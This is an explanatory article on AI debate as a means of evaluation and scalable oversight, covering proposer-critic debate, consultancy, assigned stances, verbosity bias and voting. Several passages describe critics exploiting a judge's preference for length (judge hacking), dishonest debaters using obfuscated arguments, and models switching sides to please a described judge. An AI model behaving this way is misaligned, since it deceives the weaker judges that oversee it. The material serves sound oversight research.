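# Debate between AI models as a method of evaluation: artificial disagreement, bias toward longer arguments, and when debate helps

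## How debate-style evaluation works

Debate-style evaluation checks an AI system's answer by having language models argue about it. Usually two instances of a model argue, and a person or another model reads the argument and decides whether the answer is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed the idea in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train AI systems on tasks too complicated for people to judge directly. Researchers have since used debate to grade answers and to supply rewards in training. They also use the word for some looser arrangements that have no judge or no right answer.

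### A wrong program and its critic

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) gave language models a set of competition programming problems, including one called "Construct a tree". The program receives two numbers, n and s, and has to build a rooted tree (a branching diagram that starts from one node) with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. A node's subtree is the node itself plus everything that hangs from it. The sum is smallest in a star, where every other node hangs directly from the root. The root's subtree then has n nodes and each of the other n − 1 subtrees has one, for a total of 2n − 1, so a tree with three nodes has a sum of at least 5.

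The stronger model, Qwen3.5-122B, wrote a program that rejected a request only when s was smaller than n. It would accept n = 3 and s = 3, although no such tree exists. The program was wrong and passed only four of ten hidden tests. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-35B, judged it. When the judge saw only the problem and the program, it worked through the problem's three examples and a trivial one with two nodes, then approved the program. In the debate condition, it also read the objection of a critic, a second instance of the stronger model, that the program ignored the lower bound of 2n − 1 on s. The judge derived the bound for itself and tried n = 3, s = 3, an input that neither debater had run. The resulting tree had a sum of 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 instead of the requested 3, and the judge rejected the program.

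In this format, called proposer-critic debate, one model gives and defends an answer, a second model responds to it, and the judge, who takes no part in the argument, gives the verdict. The critic's objection mattered here because the judge checked it. On another problem from the same experiments, with different models, a program printed 4 for the input 0 when the correct output was 1, and the critic named that input. The judge wrote a table of checks that credited the program with a special rule for 0, which it did not contain, and approved the program with a stated confidence of 0.99.

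### The 2018 proposal

Irving and colleagues described a more symmetrical game. Two agents see a question and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and a human judge picks the winner. The judge might be told, for example, to reward whoever said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, and both agents are copies of one model, which learns by playing against itself, much as earlier programs learned Go. After training, the model can answer questions without a debate. Running a debate to grade one particular answer, as in the tree problem, is a different use of the same game.

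The proposal for debate rests on the premise that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Its example is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge sees this single line of argument rather than a full list of considerations. Because each side picks the strongest reply it can find, when one side runs out of replies, that is evidence about all the arguments that neither side made.

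Debate is attractive because the judge can be weaker than the models it checks. A novice at Go cannot tell whether a champion program's move is good, but if two copies of the program play the game to its end, the novice can count the score. The general problem of how a less capable supervisor can keep control of a more capable system is called scalable oversight. It already arises in practice in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), where one model's verdicts serve as the reward that trains another. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge from the previous generation of models as a natural choice for training the next.

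Irving and colleagues made the hope more precise with an analogy from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. They replaced the human with a procedure H that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question q.

- A judge that answers by itself computes H(q), which covers the class of problems called P.
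- A judge that checks one proposed answer x covers the class NP, written ∃x H(q, x): there is an x that H accepts.
- With one reply allowed, the formula becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y): there is an answer x that H still accepts after every possible objection y.
- If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the question, perfect play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes.

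Counting primes shows how debate can reduce the judge's work. Suppose Alice states how many primes lie below a very large number and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must also be false, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, Bob again picks the false part, and they continue until they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests. A range of 2ⁿ numbers takes only about n halvings, and the judge only has to add, subtract and test one number.

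It is unclear how far this carries over to real models and judges. Irving and colleagues called the results analogies and the premise an empirical matter. The theorem assumes perfect play, and the debaters have to be about equally strong, since an opponent that is too weak will miss the lie. The original framework also let the honest debater simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) pointed this out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* and designed protocols in which the honest debater needs only a polynomial number, even against a dishonest opponent that uses exponentially many. Barnes and Christiano, who ran debates between people on counterintuitive physics questions, described in 2020 a problem they called obfuscated arguments, which challenges the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie. According to *Training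 Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), a debater on the wrong side could produce a chain of argument so long and complicated that the correct side had no short rebuttal.

The only experiment in the 2018 paper used images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small program that saw only six pixels of each image. It identified the right digit 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random, and 88.9% of the time when two debaters took turns choosing them. One debater defended the true digit and the other defended a false digit announced in advance. This was a test with hidden information, meaning the debaters had evidence the judge lacked, because they could see the whole image. They also could not lie about a pixel. Neither advantage exists in the tree problem, where the judge has the entire program and the debaters can assert whatever they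 like.

### Three practices that share a name

The tree problem and the digit game are both judged debate, in which two model instances argue before a judge. Much of the literature uses "multi-agent debate" for a different method, which is better called multi-agent discussion. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) had several instances of one model answer a question independently, then pasted each instance's answer into the others' prompts and asked for an updated response, over several rounds. In one example, the question was how many gems are in a chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One instance first answered 225 and another 595, the correct total. After reading the other's solution, the first instance changed its answer to 560, and a round later to 595.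 There is no judge in this method, so the answer is whatever the instances converge on, or a vote can decide if they don't converge.

Debates can also be used to rank models. In *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models via Debates*, Moniri, Hassani and Dobriban (2025) had nine models debate 25 open topics, such as whether alternative energy can replace fossil fuels, and used GPT-4 to pick the winners. The ranking came close to that of Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard based on users' votes. These topics have no answer key, so a win means that GPT-4 judged the model to have argued better. Moniri and colleagues warn that a weak judge may favor a model that seems more factual over one that is actually more factual.

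A finding about one of these practices is weak evidence about another without an argument connecting them. Du and colleagues reported that discussion made three instances of a model better at arithmetic, but that does not show that a weaker judge reading the same exchange could have told which instance was right. Similarly, a ranking that matches users' tastes does not show that its judge can tell true answers from false ones.

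### What a debate has to beat

A judge's accuracy after a debate doesn't by itself show whether the debate helped, because the judge might have done as well without it. Experiments therefore compare debate with simpler conditions, and each comparison isolates a different factor.

| Condition | What the judge receives | What debate adds if it does better |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | The question | Something beyond the judge's own knowledge |
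| Bare answer | The question and a proposed answer | Something beyond the answer itself |
| Consultancy | An answer and a one-sided defence of it | The value of opposition |
| Two consultants | Two answers, each with its own one-sided defence | Opposition, as distinct from more text and more computation |
| Majority vote | No judge: independent answers, counted | For discussion only: the value of reading one another's answers |

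*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) introduced consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer, the judge may ask questions, and no opponent argues back. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that an ordinary exchange with a chatbot has the same structure, which makes consultancy a fair picture of how people use these systems now. But in many experiments the consultant must defend an assigned answer even if it would have chosen another, and half the time the assigned answer is false. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) cautions that this probably makes consultancy easy to beat. In open consultancy, the model chooses its own answer. Elasky and colleagues used that version and also let their critic agree with the proposer, so a gain in their experiments cannot come from forcing the consultant to defend something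 false.

Comparing discussion with a majority vote shows how much of the benefit comes from exchanging arguments. On grade-school mathematics, Du and colleagues measured 77% accuracy for a single instance, 81% for a majority vote among several and 85% for discussion, so voting alone produced half of the improvement.

Another approach is to question the same judge before and after the debate. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recorded each judge's answer and confidence both times, and set up the experiment so that about half the judges started with a false belief about the topic. This design makes it possible to measure the correction rate, which is the share of initially wrong verdicts that become right after the debate, and the spoiling rate, which is the share of initially right verdicts that become wrong.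 A single accuracy figure hides both rates, because a debate that corrects ten verdicts and spoils ten others leaves accuracy unchanged.

### Who speaks when

In a sequential debate, the second speaker has an advantage because it has read the first speaker's argument from the same round. Even in the digit game, the honest player won 51.0% of games when it moved first and 68.4% when it moved second. These figures are for the four-pixel version in which the liar did not have to announce a false digit in advance. Simultaneous turns remove the advantage because both debaters write at once and each sees only the earlier rounds.

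Judges also tend to favour whichever argument appears first, or last, in the transcript. This position bias can affect the verdict even when neither debater saw the other's speech before writing. The usual remedy is to present the arguments in both orders. Carro and colleagues used simultaneous turns and also swapped the arguments within each round, which produced 200 debates from 100 questions. Moniri and colleagues ran every topic twice with the models' roles reversed, also because one side of a topic may be easier to argue. Swapping cancels the bias across many verdicts if it is about equally strong in both directions, but it does not make any single verdict less biased.

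Proposer-critic debate cannot be made symmetrical in this way because the critic needs a proposal to criticise. Some versions give the proposer a rebuttal, but this only changes who speaks last.

### Opposition to order, and the longer speech

A person's objection to an answer is a sign that something may be wrong, but a model may object only because of its prompt. Disagreement is artificial when it comes from the instruction or the reward rather than from a difference in what the models would answer. In one variant of their experiment, Kenton and colleagues told the critic to present the strongest evidence against a solution, whether or not the solution was correct. Carro and colleagues used two instances of the same model as debaters and had to require each to keep to a consistent position, because otherwise the two might have ended up saying the same thing in different words. In *Arbiters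 of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) found that models which often stayed neutral on divisive questions, such as whether many acquaintances are better than a few close friends, tended to take a side when given the role of debater or judge. An artificial objection can still reveal a real flaw, but the judge has to rely on its content, because the fact that a model objected is not evidence that the answer is wrong.

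Debate may also reward longer arguments. Verbosity bias is a judge's tendency to prefer a longer text even when the extra length doesn't make it more correct, and a debater that learns from its wins can learn to exploit this. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues without a word limit, the critic's texts grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem. They attribute this to the judge's verbosity bias, which makes it a case of judge hacking, or winning by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right. Limiting critiques to 150 words restored the balance. Radharapu and colleagues capped the texts in their own judging experiments at 100 words for the same reason. The drawback of a cap is that some true objections are long. A critic can say in one sentence that a program ignores the lower bound, but needs several more to show a weak judge why the bound is 2n − 1.

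## Where the disagreement comes from

A judge sees an objection but usually not what produced it. The developer may have assigned the debater a side, given it a role such as devil's advocate or strict judge, left it free to agree, or trained it with a reward for opposing. The objection can read the same in all four cases. The mere fact that a debater objected should influence the judge only if the same model would have agreed with a better answer.

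### What an objection tells the judge

Suppose a model has answered 100 questions, 60 of them correctly, and the judge cannot tell the right answers from the wrong ones. A critic that is free to agree or object reads each answer. It objects to 80% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones, which makes 32 justified objections and 12 unjustified ones. Before hearing from the critic, the judge should put the chance that an answer is wrong at 40%. After an objection, the chance rises to 32 out of 44, or 73%, and after agreement it falls to 8 out of 56, or 14%. The judge can draw both conclusions without reading the critic's argument.

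If the prompt instead orders the critic to object every time, it objects to all 40 wrong answers and all 60 right ones. The chance that an answer is wrong after an objection is then 40 out of 100, exactly what it was before. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the general form:

odds of wrong after an objection = odds of wrong before × P(objection | wrong) ÷ P(objection | right)

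The odds that an answer is wrong are the chance that it is wrong divided by the chance that it is right. An objection multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the chance that the critic objects to a wrong answer divided by the chance that it objects to a right one. This ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4 for the critic that is free to agree and 1 ÷ 1 = 1 for the critic ordered to object. The ordered critic's objection therefore leaves the odds unchanged, however confident it sounds.

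The content of an ordered objection is more helpful when the judge can check it well. Suppose the judge checks each objection and accepts the ordered critic's named flaw in 28 of the 40 wrong answers, but also mistakenly accepts a false flaw in 6 of the 60 right ones. When the judge accepts a flaw, the chance that the answer is wrong is 28 out of 34, or 82%. When it doesn't, the chance is 12 out of 66, or 18%, because the critic's failure to find a flaw is some reason to trust the answer. All of this information comes from the checking. A judge that cannot check the content and mistakes the ordered critic for a free one would put the chance of error at 73% for all 100 answers and reject them all, including the 60 right ones.

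Elasky and colleagues left their critic free to agree, so the judge in their programming experiments could learn from whether the critic objected as well as from the content of any objection. In most other debate experiments, the judge can learn only from the content.

### Arguing an assigned side

Debaters who are assigned opposite sides will disagree on every question, even when both would have chosen the same answer. The judge might still learn something if a model argues better for the answer it would have chosen itself. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested whether this happens in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*.

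The researchers first established what each of four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) would answer without an opponent. They asked each model 300 questions about moral dilemmas and contested matters of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence is a threat to humanity. They asked each question five times, took the model's most frequent answer as its prior belief, and then asked again in different words. They dropped every question on which any model changed its answer after the rewording, which left 145. "Belief" here means only that a model answers consistently.

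Every pair of models then debated every question in simultaneous turns, with each model arguing both sides. Each debater had three turns of about 200 words, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, picked the winner. Carro and colleagues used the wins and losses to calculate Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Each model got one rating for debates in which it argued for its belief and another for debates in which it argued against it. All four models had higher ratings when they argued for what they believed. The same pattern appeared in consultancy.

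In a second test, by contrast, GPT-5-chat compared pairs of arguments that each of the four models had written on the same question, one for the model's belief and one against it, without being told which was which. For all four models, it consistently rated the arguments against the model's belief as clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also tended to contain more evidence and examples, and they attacked the opponent more.

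Both results can be true because the tests measured different things. Haiku chose between two positions after a whole debate, while GPT-5-chat rated single arguments for qualities such as clarity, and a clear argument may still be unconvincing. Haiku also seems to have had firm views of its own. In the simultaneous debates it gave 24 verdicts on each question, and on average 84.5% of them favoured the same position, whichever models were arguing. If Haiku shares the debaters' moral views, a model that argues for its own belief is usually arguing for the position Haiku already prefers, and it will win more often even if its arguments are no better. The debaters did have systematic views. For example, they consistently put keeping the law above keeping a promise when the two conflicted. Carro and colleagues did not measure Haiku's beliefs, so their data cannot separate this explanation from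 a real difference in persuasiveness.

Their own explanation for the quality ratings is that lying takes people more effort and often produces longer, more elaborate stories, which readers may mistake for better ones. They are unsure whether this applies to AI systems, and the word limit leaves less room for large differences in length. Either way, clarity and supporting evidence were poor signs that a model was arguing for the answer it would have given itself. A judge that scores debates on these qualities could favour the position the debaters themselves reject. The questions have no right answers, so the experiment cannot show how often that would be a mistake.

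### Ordering a model to disagree

An objection that a model was told to make might affect the other debater instead of the judge, by making that debater reconsider. Qian (2026) tested this in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* with pairs drawn from three models by different developers: GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling. The pairs had already discussed 50 survey questions, such as whether a university education is more important for a boy than for a girl. With each reply, a model also gave its current answer to the survey question and labeled how far it agreed with the message it was answering, on a four-step scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree".

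Qian regenerated the next reply at 300 points in these discussions, instructing the replying model to oppose the central conclusion of the other model's message. The other model, which never saw this instruction, then replied once, and the exchange ended.

In the original discussions, 52.3% of the replies at these points strongly agreed with the message before them. Under the instruction, every reply disagreed, 26.7% of them strongly. The recipients had not been told to disagree, but the share of their replies that leaned towards disagreement also rose, from 25.7% to 76.0%. However, they changed their answer to the survey question in only 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% in the original discussions.

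The models' output probabilities did show some change. Qian used them to estimate how strongly a recipient endorsed its own earlier statement on a scale from 1 to 7, and compared the effect of the other model's message with that of neutral filler text of about the same length. Qwen's rating was 6.76 after the filler, 6.26 after the original message and 5.54 after the ordered objection, so Qwen still mostly agreed with what it had written. Inkling's rating barely changed.

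To a judge, these transcripts would look like serious disputes, although in about half the cases the first model would have strongly agreed without the instruction. The amount of disagreement in a transcript is therefore a bad measure of how uncertain the answer is. The study doesn't show that ordered objections fail to correct mistakes, because opinion questions have no correct answer and a model that keeps its position hasn't necessarily made an error.

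Models did change their answers when they accepted an argument. In the ordinary two-model discussions, a model that strongly agreed with an objection switched its answer in 55% to 100% of cases, depending on which models took part, though each group had only 16 to 20 such turns. In one of these exchanges, the objecting model had pointed out how people ordinarily read the survey question, which the other model had not considered. Qian suggests that models rarely have such missing context to offer when they all start from the same prompt and similar knowledge, and recommends giving them different information or tools instead of telling them to disagree.

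### Strict and lenient judges

Giving models different roles can also make them disagree, even when neither is assigned a verdict to defend. In *Beyond Consensus*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2026) had two instances of a model grade the same text, one strictly and one leniently. For essays, the strict judge's prompt told it to assume that the essay had flaws and to give high marks only on clear evidence to the contrary. The lenient judge's prompt told it to recognise strengths and to give at least 3 out of 5 unless there was an obvious flaw. After grading separately, the two judges read each other's scores and reasons and revised their own scores over four more rounds. The final score was the average of the two. The method is a form of multi-agent discussion in which the models discuss grades instead of answers.

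The texts were 600 Korean essays and 700 machine-written summaries of news articles, all with scores from human graders. Six models took turns as the grader. The final scores were well below the midpoint between the strict and lenient roles, so the two did not cancel out.

| Average distance from the human score (scale of 1 to 5) | Essays | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| One judge without an assigned role | −0.14 | −0.35 |
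| Strict judge alone | −0.75 | −0.61 |
| Lenient judge alone | +0.09 | −0.06 |
| Midpoint between strict and lenient | −0.33 | −0.34 |
| Strict and lenient after discussion | −0.59 | −0.45 |

On essays, the strict prompt lowered scores by 0.61 compared with the judge without a role, while the lenient prompt raised them by only 0.23, so the midpoint between the two was already below that judge's score. On summaries, the shifts were 0.26 down and 0.29 up, which put the midpoint close to the score of the judge without a role, although that judge's prompt for this task also called it strict. In both tasks, discussion then lowered the scores below the midpoint. Song and colleagues describe this as the strict stance dominating the lenient one, but the wording of the prompts may be part of the reason. In the essay task, the revision prompt allowed the strict judge to raise a score that was too harsh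 but ordered the lenient judge to lower a score it had given without grounds. In the summary task, both judges were simply told to correct themselves, and the scores fell only 0.12 below the midpoint, compared with 0.26 for the essays. This is only weak evidence that the wording mattered, because the two tasks differ in many other ways.

The scores also became less accurate. On essays, the root-mean-square error against human scores, which weights large misses more heavily, rose from 0.64 with a single judge to 0.94 with the strict and lenient pair. On summaries, it rose from 0.68 to 0.81. Two judges with the same neutral prompt stayed closer to the single judge, at 0.73 on essays and 0.69 on summaries. No pair that gave the two roles to different models beat the best single judge. However, Gemma3-27B graded essays about as accurately with the roles as without them.

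If a strict judge lowered every score by the same amount, adding that amount back would correct for the strictness. This works to some extent when the strict judge works alone. It ranked the essays nearly as well as the neutral judge, with a correlation with the human ranking of 0.499 compared with 0.504. After the strict and lenient judges discussed the essays, the correlation fell to 0.424, and adding a constant to every score cannot fix that because it leaves the ranking unchanged. The roles do not explain all of this loss, since discussion between two neutral judges also lowered the correlation on essays, to 0.451, although it made little difference on summaries.

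### Assigning stances to find errors

There is also a good argument for artificial opposition. Evaluators often miss errors in fluent text, and telling them to argue that something is wrong may make them look harder. In *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?*, Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues (2025) noticed that models that had overlooked an error in a summary could often explain it correctly once told that the summary was unfaithful, meaning it contained something the source document did not support.

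They built an evaluation method on this observation. Four instances of Llama 3 70B receive a document, a summary and a fabricated record of an earlier conversation in which two of them called the summary faithful and two called it unfaithful. The instances then argue for up to three rounds and may change their positions. If they still disagree at the end, separate judge instances read the arguments and decide by majority vote.

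Koupaee and colleagues compared this with a single model and with the same discussion without the invented opening stances. They used four collections of summaries: two of news articles (CNN and XSum), one of meetings (MeetingBank) and one of interviews (MediaSum). Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on faithful summaries and on unfaithful ones, so guessing gives 50%.

| | Balanced accuracy: single model | Discussion without stances | Discussion with stances | Errors missed, without → with stances | False alarms, without → with stances |
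|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeetingBank | 68.2% | 69.1% | 75.1% | 58% → 27% | 4% → 25% |
| MediaSum | 56.2% | 63.1% | 66.6% | 72% → 51% | 1% → 16% |
| CNN | 60.2% | 60.3% | 66.9% | 79% → 56% | 1% → 5% |
| XSum | 68.1% | 70.2% | 75.1% | 50% → 25% | 10% → 31% |

Discussion alone added little on three of the four collections, while the opening stances added 3.5 to 6.6 percentage points on all four. The paper's tables don't match exactly (one table gives a different figure, 68.1%, for MediaSum with stances), but the direction is the same throughout. The instances missed far fewer errors but also raised many more false alarms.

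Whether that is a good trade-off depends on how common errors are. If 100 of 1,000 summaries are unfaithful, then at the MeetingBank rates the method without stances flags about 42 of the unfaithful summaries and 32 of the faithful ones, so 57% of its warnings are justified. With the stances, it flags about 74 unfaithful summaries and 225 faithful ones, so only 25% of its warnings are justified. The likelihood ratio of a warning, as used in the earlier formula, falls from about 12 to about 3. This is acceptable if a person will check every flagged summary and a missed error is harmful, as it might be in medicine, but it would be a poor way to generate automatic penalties. Running three separate debates and taking a vote reduces the problem. On MeetingBank, this lowered false alarms to 12.5%, while missed errors rose only to 33%.

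Another test suggests that the instances gave some weight to the invented stances themselves. On MediaSum, Koupaee and colleagues ran the three-debate version with five instances in each debate instead of four, so that one stance had a majority. When three of the five started from "unfaithful", the method missed 37% of errors and raised false alarms on 23% of sound summaries. When three started from "faithful", it missed 72% of errors and raised false alarms on 4% of sound summaries, using the same documents and summaries. The majority stance was arbitrary and so was not evidence about a summary, but the prompt presented the stances as the other participants' assessments, and the instances had no way to detect that this was untrue.

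The case for assigning stances is therefore strongest when the aim is to find errors and something else decides which reported errors are real. Splitting the models evenly between the sides also seems important. The disagreement is still artificial, but neither verdict has the advantage of more supporters.

### Devil's advocates in human groups

Psychologists have studied a similar question in people. Groups that agree too quickly tend to make poor decisions, and a common remedy is to appoint a devil's advocate, who argues against the majority regardless of their own view. The social psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared these appointed opponents with people who really disagreed.

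Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which each participant considered how much compensation someone should receive and then saw the views of three other group members, all written in advance by the experimenters. Two members always agreed with the participant that the amount should be low. In the conditions with dissent, the third argued for a high amount, either as a sincere opinion or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The arguments were the same in both cases. The participants then listed their thoughts about the case, and the researchers counted these thoughts and separated the participants' own ideas from paraphrases of what they had read.

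Because the arguments did not differ, any difference in the participants' thinking had to come from what they knew about the source. Devil's advocates appeared mainly to make people think of more support for their original view, without leading them in new directions. A follow-up study, *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), examined the number and quality of the solutions people came up with. It also varied whether the group knew the devil's advocate's real opinion and whether that opinion matched the assigned one. Sincere dissent again worked better. In an interview with Behavioral Scientist, *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth explains that someone who truly believes something different stimulates your thinking, and that it is hard to argue properly with someone who is pretending.

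Appointed opposition can still be useful. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complicated planning task and compared devil's advocates with dialectical inquiry, a formal method in which a group works through opposing plans. The groups with devil's advocates identified better assumptions but took longer to produce their plans. The study did not compare them with groups that had a sincere dissenter, so the result is compatible with Nemeth's.

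The human results apply only partly to AI debate. People in Nemeth's experiments knew when someone was playing a role and appear to have discounted the objection. That is partly sensible, since only a sincere objection is evidence, but it also meant that they made less use of identical arguments. In the experiments by Qian and by Koupaee and colleagues, the models had no indication that the opposition was artificial. The danger there is that the reader gives an ordered objection too much credit, rather than discounting it. Nemeth also measured how people thought and what solutions they found, while a debate judge has to reach a correct verdict on an answer that someone else has proposed. One could test the connection directly by showing a model judge the same objection twice, labeled once as coming from a critic free to choose a position and once as coming from one assigned to object.

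### Free choice and rewards

If objections carry more information when models raise them freely, it seems natural to let models choose their own side. A judge who always believes a consultant with an assigned answer is right only half the time. In open consultancy, the consultant chooses which answer to defend, so if it picks the correct one on 80% of questions, a judge who always believes it will also be right 80% of the time.

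The choice may be less trustworthy if the model has hidden aims. Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, argues that letting even such a model choose can work, provided that developers train it to give the most convincing answers and justifications it can. This training gives the model a reason to choose the answer it can best defend to the judge. Whether that answer is correct depends on whether the judge finds correct answers easier to believe. Khan, who has worked on debate experiments, doubts that non-expert judges do. He points out that he could write a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and a judge who saw only one of them would accept it. In a debate, the judge sees both and has to compare them.

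Before some debates and consultancies, Carro and colleagues told a model about a judge whose outlook conflicted with the model's belief, then let the model choose its side. The models often abandoned their belief and chose the side the described judge would favor. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash did this more often in consultancy, and the two OpenAI models more often in debate. When the prompt didn't describe the judge, all four rarely switched. So a freely chosen side can reflect the model's guess about the judge's views as well as its own answer, and the judge learns little from arguments for a view it already holds.

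How free a model is to object also depends on its instructions. Qian varied the tone of the instructions in the ordinary discussions but never ordered a model to take the opposite view. Under friendly instructions to look for common ground, models strongly agreed with the other's message in 71% to 96% of replies, depending on the group of models. Under hostile instructions to test each position and not agree without a substantive reason, they did so in 10% to 19%. With no instruction about tone, the figure was 65% to 92%. A critic with friendly instructions may therefore let real errors pass, and one with hostile instructions may object so often that its objections are weak evidence of an error. Anyone using a critic's objections as evidence needs to know how often that critic, with that prompt, objects to correct answers.

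A reward can push a critic to object every time, even when the prompt allows it to agree. Suppose a critic in training earns one point when the judge rejects the answer and nothing otherwise. Agreeing will hardly ever earn it a point, so it does best by always objecting. Some trained critics have ended up doing this. The likelihood ratio of an objection is then 1, as it is when the critic is ordered to object. Now suppose the critic also loses c points whenever the judge dismisses its objection. If it expects the judge to accept the objection with probability p, objecting earns p − c(1 − p) on average. It should object only when p is greater than c/(1 + c), which is one half for a penalty of one point. The judge can then learn something from the critic's silence again. But p is the chance that the judge will accept the objection, whether or not the answer is wrong. The critic will therefore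 stay silent about a real error that it cannot make the judge understand, and it will attack a correct answer that it can make look wrong.

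## Why copies of one model often fail to correct each other

When models in a multi-agent discussion are free to agree, they tend to converge on one answer, but that answer is often no more accurate than the one they would have chosen by voting at the start.

### One round of discussion

*If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a discussion of a multiple-choice question about what someone feels when having fun. Three instances first answered separately. The first and third chose "pleasure" and the second chose "laughter". The program running the discussion then showed each instance the other two answers and prompted it to update its own. All three updated at the same time, so none had access to the others' new answers.

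The first instance switched to "laughter", which it called a more direct expression of fun. The third also switched to "laughter", partly because another instance had chosen it. The second switched to "pleasure" because the other two had chosen that. They still disagreed two to one, but the majority had changed from "pleasure" to "laughter" without any instance contributing a new fact.

### What a vote gains from several answers

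A vote can improve accuracy without any discussion. Suppose three agents each answer a question correctly 70% of the time and their errors are independent. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. If all three always give the same answer, the majority is right only 70% of the time. If they share a single answer half the time and answer independently otherwise, the majority is right 74.2% of the time, halfway between the two.

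Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, express this loss as an effective group size:

effective number of agents = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

N is the actual number of agents, and ρ is the correlation between their answers, from 0 for independent answers to 1 for identical ones. At a correlation of 0.5, five agents are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones, and even a thousand are equivalent to slightly less than two. The formula comes from an upper limit on how often a vote fails, so it doesn't give the vote's exact accuracy.

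Copies of one model have correlated errors because they have the same training. Their answers differ only because a model picks its words partly at random. Suppose a model always answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, gets each of another 40 right three times out of four, and always gets the last 20 wrong because of gaps in its training. Its average accuracy is 70%. A vote among three copies raises this to 73.8% by correcting some of the occasional errors, but adding more copies cannot raise it above 80%, because every copy gets the last 20 questions wrong.

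Copies of one model often give the same answer. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) drew five answers per question from each of two small models. Qwen2.5-7B gave an average of only 1.45 different answers per question, and Llama 3.1-8B gave 1.92. Qwen's five answers were all wrong on about 21% of the questions. A vote must fail on those questions, and a discussion can succeed only if a copy works out an answer that none of them started with.

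### Why expected correctness does not change

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) presents a mathematical model in which instances do not, on average, learn from reading one another. Discussion might still help if they did.

In this mathematical model, an instance's belief is a list of weights, one for each possible answer. To answer, the instance draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of generating random probabilities that add up to 1, and then picks an answer according to them. Each answer's average probability is its share of the total weight. If the right answer has a weight of 7 and a wrong one has 3, the instance answers correctly 70% of the time over many attempts.

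After reading a round of answers, including its own, the instance adds one ball to the urn for each answer. With three instances, the number of balls rises from 10 to 13.

| Right answers among the three | Probability | Chance that an instance is right next time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 34.3% | 10/13 = 76.9% |
| 2 | 44.1% | 9/13 = 69.2% |
| 1 | 18.9% | 8/13 = 61.5% |
| 0 | 2.7% | 7/13 = 53.8% |

The average of the last column, weighted by the probabilities, is exactly 70%. The same holds for any urn. If an instance has total weight A and a probability p of being right, and it reads n answers that are each right with probability p, its expected probability after the round is

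(A × p + n × p) ÷ (A + n) = p

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value. A gambler's money in a fair game, for example, rises and falls but doesn't grow on average. Some discussions likewise move towards the right answer and others away from it, and more rounds don't change the average accuracy.

The result depends on two assumptions. The first is that instances only count answers. A careful proof and a confused guess each add one ball, so the mathematical model leaves out the exchange of reasons that discussion is supposed to provide. The second is that the answers an instance reads are, on average, as likely to be right as its own. This is true of identical copies that all read one another, but it can fail if each reads only some of the others.

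Choi and colleagues give the example of four copies in a ring, each of which reads its own answer and those of its two neighbours. Each copy starts with a 50% chance of being right. If only one answers correctly, the copy opposite never sees the right answer, and its chance falls to 20%, while the other three fall to 40%. In the next round, the copy opposite is expected to improve because its neighbours are now more reliable. But it is also expected to lower their combined chances by as much as it gains, so the expected average stays at 35%.

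In a martingale, each instance's expected accuracy stays constant, but the vote can still become less accurate because instances that have read the same answers are more likely to be right or wrong together. In the urn example, the vote is right 78.4% of the time before the exchange and 78.0% after one round. If the instances are easily swayed, with starting weights of 0.7 and 0.3 instead of 7 and 3, the vote after one round is right only 74.5% of the time.

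### Voting and discussion on seven benchmarks

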